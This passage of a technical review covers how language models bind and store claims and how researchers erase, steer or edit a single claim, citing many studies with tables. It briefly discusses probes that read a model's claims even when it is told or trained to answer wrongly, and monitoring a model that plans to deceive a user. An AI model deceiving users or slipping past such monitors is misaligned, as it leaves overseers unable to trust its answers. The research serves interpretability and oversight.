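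*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the erased information without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the information in encrypted form.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, obtain a guarantee by making assumptions about that process. They train an encoder to turn the vector x into a vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the label. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any statistical dependence between z and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the label, no classifier can recover the label from z, and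 z keeps all the other information in x.

In tests on short biographies, the method preserved more information about professions than the previous best method, Obliviator, when both left the same amount of gender information. This was true even when Obliviator had access to the profession labels during training. However, the guarantee describes an ideal solution, which training may not reach.

The decoder could also help delete a claim. Given z and the label "no prize claim", it produces a vector in the original space that should represent the same sentence without the claim. This is much closer to the target than a vector that only hides whether the claim was there, although the operation is no longer linear. The proof assumes that the rest of the sentence is independent of the claim, but a sentence about Curie is far more likely to mention Nobel Prizes than one about a plumber. In a simulation,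 Simai and colleagues found that small departures from independence caused only small losses. An editor could also create independence by training on sentences written both with and without the claim.

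## How language models keep several claims apart

Concept erasure treats a claim as a single property that a sentence either has or lacks. But a claim has parts, and a text that makes several claims often has several parts of the same kind. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist" contains two names and two occupations. Suppose that Laura is really a chemist, and that an editor wants to remove the claim about her. If the text's vector were simply the sum

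Greg + nurse + Laura + physicist,

then, as with sums of word vectors, "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse" would have the same vector. Subtracting "Laura" and "physicist" from it would leave "Greg" and "nurse", a claim that the second text never made.

This is the binding problem. A representation has to record which attribute belongs to which entity, as well as which attributes and entities occur. Language models must solve this somehow, because they can answer "What does Laura do?" after either text. What an editor should subtract depends on how they solve it.

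A model could use a separate vector for every claim, such as "Laura is a physicist". With 1,000 names and 1,000 occupations, it would need a million vectors. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) consider a similar scheme, with one vector for each combination of a word and a grammatical position, and think it unlikely because it would also need too many vectors.

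### Sums of products

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) represents a pair by multiplying every number in one part's vector by every number in the other's. The result is a matrix called the tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. A text with several pairs is represented by the sum of their matrices.

Let Greg be (1, 0), Laura (1, 1), nurse (2, 1) and physicist (1, 3).

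| Content | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| nurse ⊗ Greg | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| physicist ⊗ Laura | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Greg is a nurse, Laura is a physicist | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Greg is a physicist, Laura is a nurse | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |

The two texts now have different matrices, although both are built from the same four vectors. Subtracting physicist ⊗ Laura from the third row of the table leaves exactly nurse ⊗ Greg.

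If the editor doesn't know Laura's occupation, they can recover it by multiplying the text's matrix by (0, 1), a vector whose dot product is 0 with Greg's vector and 1 with Laura's. The result of this step, called unbinding, is (1, 3), the vector for "physicist". The tensor product of that vector with Laura's is the matrix to subtract. Unbinding is exact as long as the names' vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With two numbers per name, a third name would break this condition. Smolensky's earlier paper, *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), says the representation "saturates gracefully" as structures grow. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain accurate in practice even without independence.

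Names and occupations fail the parallelogram test in this example, because changing "nurse" to "physicist" shifts Greg's matrix by the rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0) but Laura's by (−1, −1) and (2, 2). Whole claims pass the test, because adding physicist ⊗ Laura always adds the same matrix. So a model that adds whole claims could fail every test of additivity at the level of words and still allow an editor to subtract a claim.

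McCoy and colleagues' example pairs words with grammatical roles, so "cats chase dogs" becomes cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object. If a second clause, "birds chase worms", used the same three roles, the sum would contain two subjects and two objects but would not show which subject goes with which object. "Cats chase worms and birds chase dogs" would have the same sum, so the roles also have to distinguish the clauses.

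To test whether real networks have such a structure, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to a network's vectors, then run the network with the formula's output in place of those vectors. They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters. With roles that count a letter's position from both ends, the networks still produced the right list in at least 99.98% of cases. They mostly failed when every letter had the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. McCoy and colleagues also report good approximations for seven large language models, using the hidden state at the full stop of sentences, some of which had two clauses. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on sentences that did.

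Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three sentence encoders, and over 60% in the hidden states of three language models. Any of the unexplained variation that depends on the claim would remain after the subtraction. The results are good evidence that the contributions of a subject and an object add together, but they don't show whether the contributions of two claims do, because each sentence makes only one claim.

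### Matching labels

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models use matching labels, which they call binding IDs, to keep track of which things belong together. In their main example, a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model is then asked which city one of them lives in. They propose that the hidden states at "Alice" and "France" both contain one binding ID, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" both contain another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

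In their formula, the hidden state at a name or a country is a sum of two vectors:

name e in pair k: f(e) + b(k)

country a in pair k: f′(a) + b′(k).

The vector b(k) depends only on the pair's number, not on who or what is in the pair. Feng and Steinhardt used a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters to test two predictions that follow from this.

They predicted that each hidden state contains its own word and an ID, but not the other word in the pair, and they call this property factorizability. To test it, they ran the model on another text, such as one that begins with Carol living in the capital of Italy, and copied the hidden states at "Italy" over those at "France" in the first text. When asked about Alice, the model then favoured Italy's capital, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the copied states had contained "Carol", the model could not have connected them with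 Alice. When they also copied Carol's hidden states over Alice's, the model connected Carol with Italy and gave all the countries roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

Position independence is the prediction that the model matches names to countries by their IDs rather than by their places in the text. Transformers encode each token's position separately, so Feng and Steinhardt could move the hidden states of the two names past each other without changing anything else, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general bias toward countries that come later.

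They then changed the IDs themselves. They computed the difference between the second pair's ID vector and the first's by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to one country's hidden states and subtracted it from the other's, which should swap the two IDs. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original text supports.

| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
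|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries, using a random vector of the same length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Each edit reverses nearly every answer on its own, but the two cancel out when combined, as they should if the model only checks whether the IDs match.

These linear edits work almost perfectly, but they also show that neither token has a vector for "Alice lives in Paris". The claim consists of a match between the two tokens' hidden states, so an editor can't remove it by subtracting a claim vector from one of them.

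An editor could destroy the match instead. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the difference from the second pair's name and country, which gave both pairs the same ID, and accuracy fell to chance. For Greg and Laura, this would remove the link between person and occupation for both of them. To delete only the claim about Laura, the editor would need to give "physicist" an ID that matches neither name. Spare IDs seem plentiful, because weighted sums of the known ID vectors also work as IDs if they are far enough from the others. But the word "physicist" would still imply that someone is a physicist, and the model might assign the occupation to Laura anyway because she would be the only person without one.

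Binding IDs are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, and the swaps worked better in larger models. In texts with three pairs, IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the task about capitals, compared with 0.88 for the task's own IDs and 0.33 for chance. IDs from short biographies gave only 0.47. In one question-answering task, however, the model used "direct binding" instead of binding IDs.

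Whether a model develops IDs may depend more on its training data than on its design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch and found that more varied data favoured the ID mechanism. They found a sign of it even in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers.

### Reading claims out of hidden states

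If the model uses IDs to keep track of claims, a program that compares IDs should be able to list the claims. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes such a program, built for a Llama-based model with 13 billion parameters. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

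The difficult step is finding the directions in which hidden states store IDs. The swap experiments needed only the difference between two IDs, and that difference doesn't show how a name's ID vector relates to the matching attribute's ID vector. Feng and colleagues searched for this relationship.

1. They took a text with two pairs and moved all the IDs to the midpoint between the original ones. The model could then only guess, with an average probability of 0.5 for the right answer.
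2. They considered adding a vector x to the first name's hidden state and −x to the second's, and a vector y to the first attribute's and −y to the second's.
3. They defined F(x, y) as the average probability of the right answers after this change. It rises above 0.5 if x and y work as matching IDs.
4. They computed the second derivatives of F, which measure how strongly each direction of x works together with each direction of y. These form a matrix H.

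For small changes, F(x, y) is roughly 0.5 + x · Hy. If H has 0.1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, x = y = (1, 0) raises the probability to 0.6, while x = y = (0, 1) leaves it at 0.5, so only the first direction carries IDs. In the real model, exchanging two people's hidden states in just 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough to exchange their attributes. This worked even in texts with three people, although the search had used only two.

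Linear probes then mark each token that represents a name, country, occupation or food. For each country, occupation and food, the program looks up the name whose hidden state matches best in the 50 dimensions.

Each test text described two people and contained six claims. The table shows how often the probes recovered exactly those six. It also gives a more lenient score, the Jaccard index, which is the number of claims in both the probes' list and the correct list, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the probes get five claims right and one wrong, for example, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also asked the model a question about each claim.

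| Text | Probes, all six right | Probes, Jaccard | Questions, all six right | Questions, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

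The probes were trained only on the templates, so their scores on the stories are impressive. Many of the errors on the stories have nothing to do with binding. In Spanish, the probes identified the right names in 92% of texts, the right countries in 88%, the right occupations in 74% and the right foods in 58%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of texts, and the full list was right in 26%. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the Jaccard index on the templates fell to 0.33, the score for assigning every attribute to the same person.

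The last two rows of the table are relevant to checking an edit. Telling the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but not the probes' lists, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a claim has gone from the hidden states. But binding and answering are not fully separate. When texts described people whose gender went against the stereotype for their occupation, both the model's answers and the probes were biased, though the probes less so.

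Truth probes indicate that something in a text is false but not what. Propositional probes complement them by listing what the text claims, true or false, so the editor can check each claim separately. But the method covers a very narrow range of claims. It infers the relation from the type of word, so any occupation that matches Greg becomes WorksAs. It can't output a denial, so "Greg is not a nurse" might well produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Feng and colleagues also found that in a text with three people, the matching score didn't clearly separate the second and third, so they think the method may be too noisy for more than two.

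### Longer texts and several claims about one person

Experiments with two or three pairs can't show how a model handles twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with an intervention that separates three ways of finding an answer. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question asks about Tim. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question asks about Ann. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the second question into the run on the original text, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer.

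- If the copied state means "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
- If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it points to "pie" directly, the answer should be "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

With 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. There the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when it came first. This is because the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so the model needs some other link back to Tim to answer "Who loves tea?"

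A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A positional mechanism is compatible with position independence, because the model can record "second pair" in a hidden state when it first processes the text, and that record stays the same if someone later moves the state. Factorizability is harder to extend to long texts, because the lexical mechanism seems to require the hidden state at "pie" to contain some trace of "Pete". Changing only the ID there would leave this trace in place, and the model could still use it to connect "pie" with "Pete".

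The Curie sentence raises a different problem because both claims are about the same person. An ID that only identifies the entity would label "Warsaw" and "three" the same. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied such texts, in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so Berlin is (2, 2) and Austin is (2, 1). A linear regression on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B predicted both numbers almost perfectly from an attribute's hidden state, using only two to five dimensions.

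In two of those dimensions, the attributes form a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. Dai and colleagues moved the hidden state at "Berlin" around this grid. The model favoured the answer "Berlin" most strongly when the state was in its own cell. Shifting hidden states within the grid's dimensions sharply reduced accuracy, while shifting them in random directions had little or no effect.

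This is encouraging for the Curie sentence, since the birthplace and the prizes would have different cells. But Dai and colleagues phrased their questions unusually, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", because a direct question would let the model match words instead of using the grid. So the grid may matter less when someone asks directly where Jose lives.

### How a model handles a claim that the text takes back

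A text can cancel one of its own claims. "The jar is in Box 2. Remove the jar from Box 2" requires a model to do roughly what someone subtracting a claim from a vector is trying to do, and the model's method is cruder than one might hope. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

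Tang and colleagues first tested whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of all the boxes in one place. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes on the hidden state at the final "the" predicted whether an object was in the box in question with accuracy near 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in had accuracy below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The model seems to gather information about one box when the sentence makes clear which box is relevant. They also tried other tokens, including the full stop after the last instruction, and none worked better.

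McCoy and colleagues found a whole sentence's content at the full stop, but their texts were much shorter and nothing in them changed. In a longer text, an editor probably can't find all the claims in one hidden state and would have to edit the tokens where the text makes the false claim.

The models handled removal by attaching a kind of "removed" tag to the object. The tag makes the model less likely to name that object for any box, not just for the one in the instruction. Tang and colleagues predicted the errors this should cause. If there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removing the first should make the model overlook the second. CodeLlama-13B made this error in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that never contained it made the smaller model lose the hat from its real box 84% of the time. (Erasing the tag with a projection often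 brought the object back.)

Subtracting "physicist" from a sum of concepts has the same fault, because it would also affect any other physicist in the text. The models have more precise ways of updating pairs. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) traces how Gemma and Llama models pass on changed bindings and use them to answer questions. The information is in different places in the two families, so an edit designed for one might not work in the other.

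### Who did what to whom

"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested where three recent models store this difference. They looked particularly at the J-space, the part of a hidden state that maps onto words. Every word in the vocabulary has a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, and they approximated each hidden state with a sum of up to 16 of these directions. Researchers have proposed reading the J-space to monitor what a model is about to do. Such a monitor would need to distinguish a model that plans to deceive a user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

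The table shows how accurately a linear probe at the end of the sentence classified whether a given person was the one acting. Chance is 0.5.

| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Everything outside the J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same size as the J-space | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |

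The J-space did slightly worse than random directions, even with nonlinear probes. Someone looking for a claim to edit among the words that a hidden state suggests would find "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat", but hardly anything about who treated whom.

The J-space can still matter for roles, since removing its ten most active directions at the person's name in Gemma-3-27B-IT cut accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The same removal caused no clear damage in the other two models. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by pushing hidden states along a fitted direction, but this failed. The edits may have been too weak, because a separate check of the editing method also failed in all three models.

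The high accuracies in the table are for word pairs the probe had seen in training. The study used three pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy from the full hidden state at the end of the sentence was 0.283, well below chance. They attribute this to their test setup, because every part of the hidden state showed the same reversal. At the person's name, accuracy was above chance but low, from 0.594 to 0.644.

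Tensor products suggest another explanation. If a sentence is a sum of people paired with roles, the difference between "the doctor treated the nurse" and its reverse is

(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient),

where the agent is the one who acts and the patient the one acted on. For the driver and the passenger, it is (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). A probe trained on the first difference can detect the second only if doctor − nurse and driver − passenger point in similar directions, and if they point in opposite directions, it gets the labels backwards. At the name itself, the difference would be doctor ⊗ (agent − patient) for one word and driver ⊗ (agent − patient) for the other. Two occupations probably have something in common, so a probe should transfer a little better there, as it did.

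Three pairs are too few to confirm this, and the figures are noisy. In Qwen3.6-27B, a random subspace transferred better at the name (0.713) than the full hidden state (0.594). But if the explanation is right, a direction that removes "the doctor treated the nurse" would not work for "the driver thanked the passenger", even though the roles are the same. The editor would have to compute a new direction from the vectors for the people and their roles. McCoy and colleagues' success with "scientist" as a subject suggests this is possible even for combinations that were not used to fit the formula.

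## Editing one claim inside a language model and checking the result

In a language model, a claim is spread over the hidden states of several tokens. Someone editing the claim has to decide which states to change, estimate what the claim contributes to each, and subtract those contributions while the model runs. They can then check whether the edit worked by looking at the model's subsequent behavior.

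### Estimating the edit from matched prompts

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, went through these steps with programming tasks. Their prompts specify a function, such as one that sums the digits of a number, and a programming language. They asked whether an edit could change one and leave the other alone. For the Curie sentence, the same procedure would look like this:

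1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the prize claim, such as "Jonas Falk was born in Oslo and won three Nobel Prizes" and "Jonas Falk was born in Oslo". Give them all the same ending, such as "Here are some questions about this person", and pad the shorter prompts so that the ending occupies the same token positions in each.
2. Run the model on every prompt and save the vectors at the chosen layers and positions.
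3. For each pair, subtract the vectors without the claim from those with it, then average the differences over all pairs. Leave out sentences about Curie, so that a success shows that the shift carries over to a new context.
4. Run the model on the Curie sentence, subtract the average differences at the matching layers and positions, and let the model continue.

If Z(p, c) is the set of saved vectors for claim p in context c, the edit is

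Δ = average over c of [Z(p, c) − Z(no claim, c)], Z′ = Z − Δ.

This applies the parallelogram test to a running model. Averaging cancels what the contexts contribute on their own, but not the interaction between the claim and its context.

Christensen and colleagues edited keys and values, the vectors a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when processing later ones. They replaced one function with another, added a function to a prompt that named none, and added both a function and a programming language to a prompt that named neither. A trial succeeded only if the resulting program passed its tests. In three recent language models and a recurrent network, edits estimated from other programming languages worked nearly as well as those estimated from the same language. Changing three properties at once was much harder. They did not try deleting a function from a prompt, the reverse of adding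 one.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers chose four tasks that the models handled well, and they think using identical wording in all the prompts probably helped. They also found that the edit interacted with the programming language. When they used a vector estimated only from Haskell to make a Java program iterative, the result was valid Java in a style typical of Haskell. An edit estimated on sentences about chemists might similarly leave a trace of chemistry in a sentence about a novelist.

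### Why editing one position can fail

In every layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. By layer 12, the full stop after "Prizes" may already contain the prize claim, and so may the tokens of any question that follows. Editing "Prizes" at layer 12 changes what attention copies from it afterward, but not the copies already made. An edit at layer 1 would come before most of the copying, but the hidden state at "Prizes" then represents little more than the word itself. There may be no layer at which the claim is complete but still confined to one token.

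Christensen and colleagues tested how much of a task description a model copies into its representations of later words. They let the model read a whole prompt, then blocked its access to the description while it wrote the program. It could use only the end of the prompt, which had the same words for every task. The best coding models still solved many of the tasks. In a later test, the prompt contained an example program instead of a description. Gemma-4-31B wrote a correct program in all 40 trials when it had access to the example and in 31 when that access was blocked, although the researchers had picked algorithms that models could often still write despite the blocking. Hiding the words of a false claim after a model has read them may therefore leave much of the claim's content available to the model.

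Editing only the later tokens can also fail, because the model can still attend to "three" in its original position. A thorough edit has to cover the claim's own tokens and every later token that carries information from them.

How much a model copies from earlier tokens into later ones depends on its design. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data with a similar structure. A transformer that could attend only to the previous eight tokens stored the task in the ending, and adding a function and a language there worked in 99% of trials. A transformer that could attend to all earlier tokens predicted the data equally well, but the same edit worked in only 9% of trials because the model had direct access to the earlier tokens and little need to copy from them.

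### Early experiments on described situations

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) edited the representation of a described fact in BART and T5. Each model has an encoder that turns text into vectors and a decoder that generates a continuation from them. In one text, several beakers hold coloured liquid and the first is then emptied. A second text begins the same way, but the second beaker is emptied instead. In the encoder's output for the first text, the researchers replaced the vectors for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. The decoder's continuation should then be consistent with both beakers being empty and never, for example, involve pouring from either.

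The table shows how often T5's next instruction was possible given the empty beakers named in each column.

| Vectors given to the decoder | First empty | Second empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the text that empties the first | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| From the text that empties the second | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

For the second beaker, the edit worked almost as well as a text that actually described emptying it. But the edit also lowered the score for the first beaker from 93.0% to 86.8%, although nothing about that beaker should have changed. With BART, the edit was less successful (64.8% for the second beaker), and the score for the first beaker fell further, from 96.2% to 86.7%.

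This edit was a replacement, and it required running the model on a text that already described the desired situation. It also relied on the information being local. A linear probe could read a beaker's contents from that beaker's own description but hardly at all from the descriptions of the others. In a text-based adventure game, however, Li and colleagues could read an object's state almost as well from mentions of a different object. With T5, the probe got the full state right for 93.2% of objects this way, compared with 94.6% from mentions of the object itself. In such a text, a local replacement would probably leave more of the old information in place.

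Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced REMEDI, which adds a vector to the hidden state at an entity's name:

z = h_entity + W h_attribute + b.

h_attribute is the model's average representation of a phrase such as "plays the oboe". Training adjusts W and b until the model continues the text as if the phrase were true of the entity. When a new fact contradicts something the model has learned, training also makes the old answer less likely, so REMEDI is closer to correcting a claim than to deleting it.

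The main test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and false claims such as that a footballer plays tennis. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the last one measures how similar the model's descriptions of the entity are before and after the edit.

| Method | Prefers the new fact | Similar entities unaffected | Entity still described alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the new fact before the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
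| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |

The middle column is not very informative, because an edit to one name in one text cannot affect a prompt about someone else. The last column matters more for a sentence with two claims about Curie, and REMEDI did worse on it than stating the fact in words. When Hernandez and colleagues edited the model's representation of the mathematician Leonhard Euler so that he worked in opera, the model's output also gave his birthplace as Venice. Some of this is reasonable, since a composer's life would differ from a mathematician's in many ways. But an edit meant to change only Curie's prizes would fail if it also changed her birthplace.

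### Later methods

*The Anatomy of an Edit*, by Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), presents a method called MEGA. It collects hidden states from prompts that evoke the old fact and from prompts that evoke the new one, then fits a map from the first group to the second. MEGA applies this map in a range of middle and late layers, but only when a detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. Like REMEDI, it does not change the model's weights.

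On one benchmark with LLaMA2-7B, MEGA produced the new answer in 99% of cases, produced it for paraphrased prompts in 91%, and left answers to unrelated prompts unchanged in 89%. A second benchmark contains harder questions about the subject of the edited fact. The table compares MEGA with stating the new fact in the prompt.

| Test | MEGA | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.82 | 0.93 |
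| Subject under another name | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Multi-step questions, first kind | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Multi-step questions, second kind | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Other facts about the subject unchanged | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The last row most closely measures whether Curie's birthplace would survive the edit, and MEGA preserved only a third of such facts. The prompt did much better, though it scored only 0.39 with the older GPT2-XL. Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits per benchmark, and both models are old, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the gap between 0.89 for unrelated prompts and 0.33 for the same subject shows that testing only unrelated facts can miss a lot of damage.

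*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) tries to limit this damage by searching for a vector that makes a chosen answer more likely at the entity's position, while penalising changes to a small set of unrelated facts. It reports only one case, which changes the model's answer about Barack Obama's spouse. For a claim in a text, the penalty should cover the other claims in the same sentence.

*CoRect* (2026) weakens the parts of a hidden state that suppress the right answer, rather than adding a vector that promotes it. But it infers the right answer from the prompt, and in the Curie sentence the prompt contains the error, so this method might well strengthen "three".

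### Combining several vectors

Correcting the sentence could require subtracting a vector for "three" and adding one for "two". A text with several errors would need several edits. Researchers have tested how well steering vectors combine, mostly with styles and behaviours rather than facts.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of similes, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Combining two vectors lowered the average strength of the traits by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. Methods that kept the traits stronger often made the text incoherent. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the traits.

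Such failures could arise because the vectors overlap, but reducing the overlap may not be enough to prevent them. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the output language with one for short answers. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, apart from a slight overlap in late layers. In all four models, the combination still did worse on average than asking the model for a short answer in that language.

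*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, by Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), replaces each vector with a matrix C that covers many directions. If a concept's examples have strength σ along some direction, C keeps a share σ / (σ + α⁻²) of a vector's component along it, where α is a setting. "Not C" is the identity matrix minus C, a softer version of the projections used for negation in search engines. With α = 10 and σ = 0.09, C keeps 90% of the component and "not C" keeps 10%.

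"Not C" also removes part of any concept that overlaps with C, and it removes more when the overlap, measured from 0 to 1, is larger. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues could suppress sentiment and keep at least 80% of the political structure. Abortion and LGBTQ rights, two related topics, overlapped by about 0.50. If two claims about Curie's life overlapped that much, completely removing one claim's main directions would also remove about half of the other's.

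Plain addition worked better in the programming experiments, perhaps because training data contains the same functions written in many languages. Facts about people also recur in many combinations, but none of these studies added or removed two separate facts about one person.

### A new state or only a new answer

An edit can change the model's answer from "three" to "two" without changing how the model interprets the text. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish edits that change only the answer from edits that also change the interpretation.

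Researchers trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the model's hidden state at a written token to change one part of the state it represented, but left the text as it was. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. In those cases the model computed from the new value, because the next move would have made no difference if the edit had merely pushed the model towards some answer.

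Ordinary steering gave different results. The researchers gave Qwen and Llama models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed what the task was. A function vector, which is an average of attention outputs from prompts with correct examples, can restore the right behaviour when added at the last token. The researchers compared its effect with that of the hidden states the model produces for a correct prompt. In the table, 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as inserting those hidden states at the chosen layer and every later one.

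| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's hidden state, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other vectors of that same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they worked without recreating the hidden state the model would have had at that layer. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors did slightly better than the function vector, while a random one reached only 0.175. Comparing the function vector only with random vectors would have made it look far more specific than it was.

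Shih and colleagues examined one task and one layer per model, choosing the layer because steering worked well there. The failure in the first row may also be another case of information held elsewhere, since the model could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens. But the size comparison is useful for editing claims because the difference between matched prompts has a natural size. Christensen and colleagues added their difference without enlarging it. If an editor has to multiply the prize vector by 20 before the answer changes, the edit is probably overriding the answer rather than removing the claim.

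### Consequences that survive

Editing a model's weights is a different operation because it changes what the model learned in training, and so affects every text. The false number in the Curie sentence comes from the text, and the model may well have stored the right one. But research on weight editing offers the most detailed evidence of how a fact can survive an edit through its connections to other facts.

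In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) edited Llama3-8B so that Harry Potter's school became Ilvermorny instead of Hogwarts. When asked directly, the edited model was more likely to answer Ilvermorny than Hogwarts. But they had identified 100 chains of questions that led to Hogwarts, for example through Harry's house, Gryffindor, which belongs to that school. After the edit, 80 of the chains still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time.

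Each chain's score is the product of the original answers' probabilities after the edit, divided by the same product before the edit. For example, a two-step chain with probabilities of 1 and 0.9 before the edit and 0.9 and 0.8 after it scores 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. The one-step question about Harry's school scored 0.20, but the two-step chains averaged 0.81.

Methods that removed more of the old fact also damaged more of the connected knowledge. Over a larger set of edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit left an average of 0.51 of the old facts recoverable and kept 0.89 of the connected knowledge, while ROME left 0.13 and kept 0.69.

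A text can contain such chains too. Suppose the Curie sentence continues with "one more than Linus Pauling". Pauling won two, so the model can work out "three" again after it is removed from the hidden states. The claim still follows unless the editor also removes the comparison.

### Checking an edit of the Curie sentence

The entailment standard set out earlier defines what should follow from the edited sentence. To apply it, the editor can ask the model questions after the edit and compare its answers with those it gives after reading "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". This comparison avoids blaming the edit for mistakes the model would make anyway.

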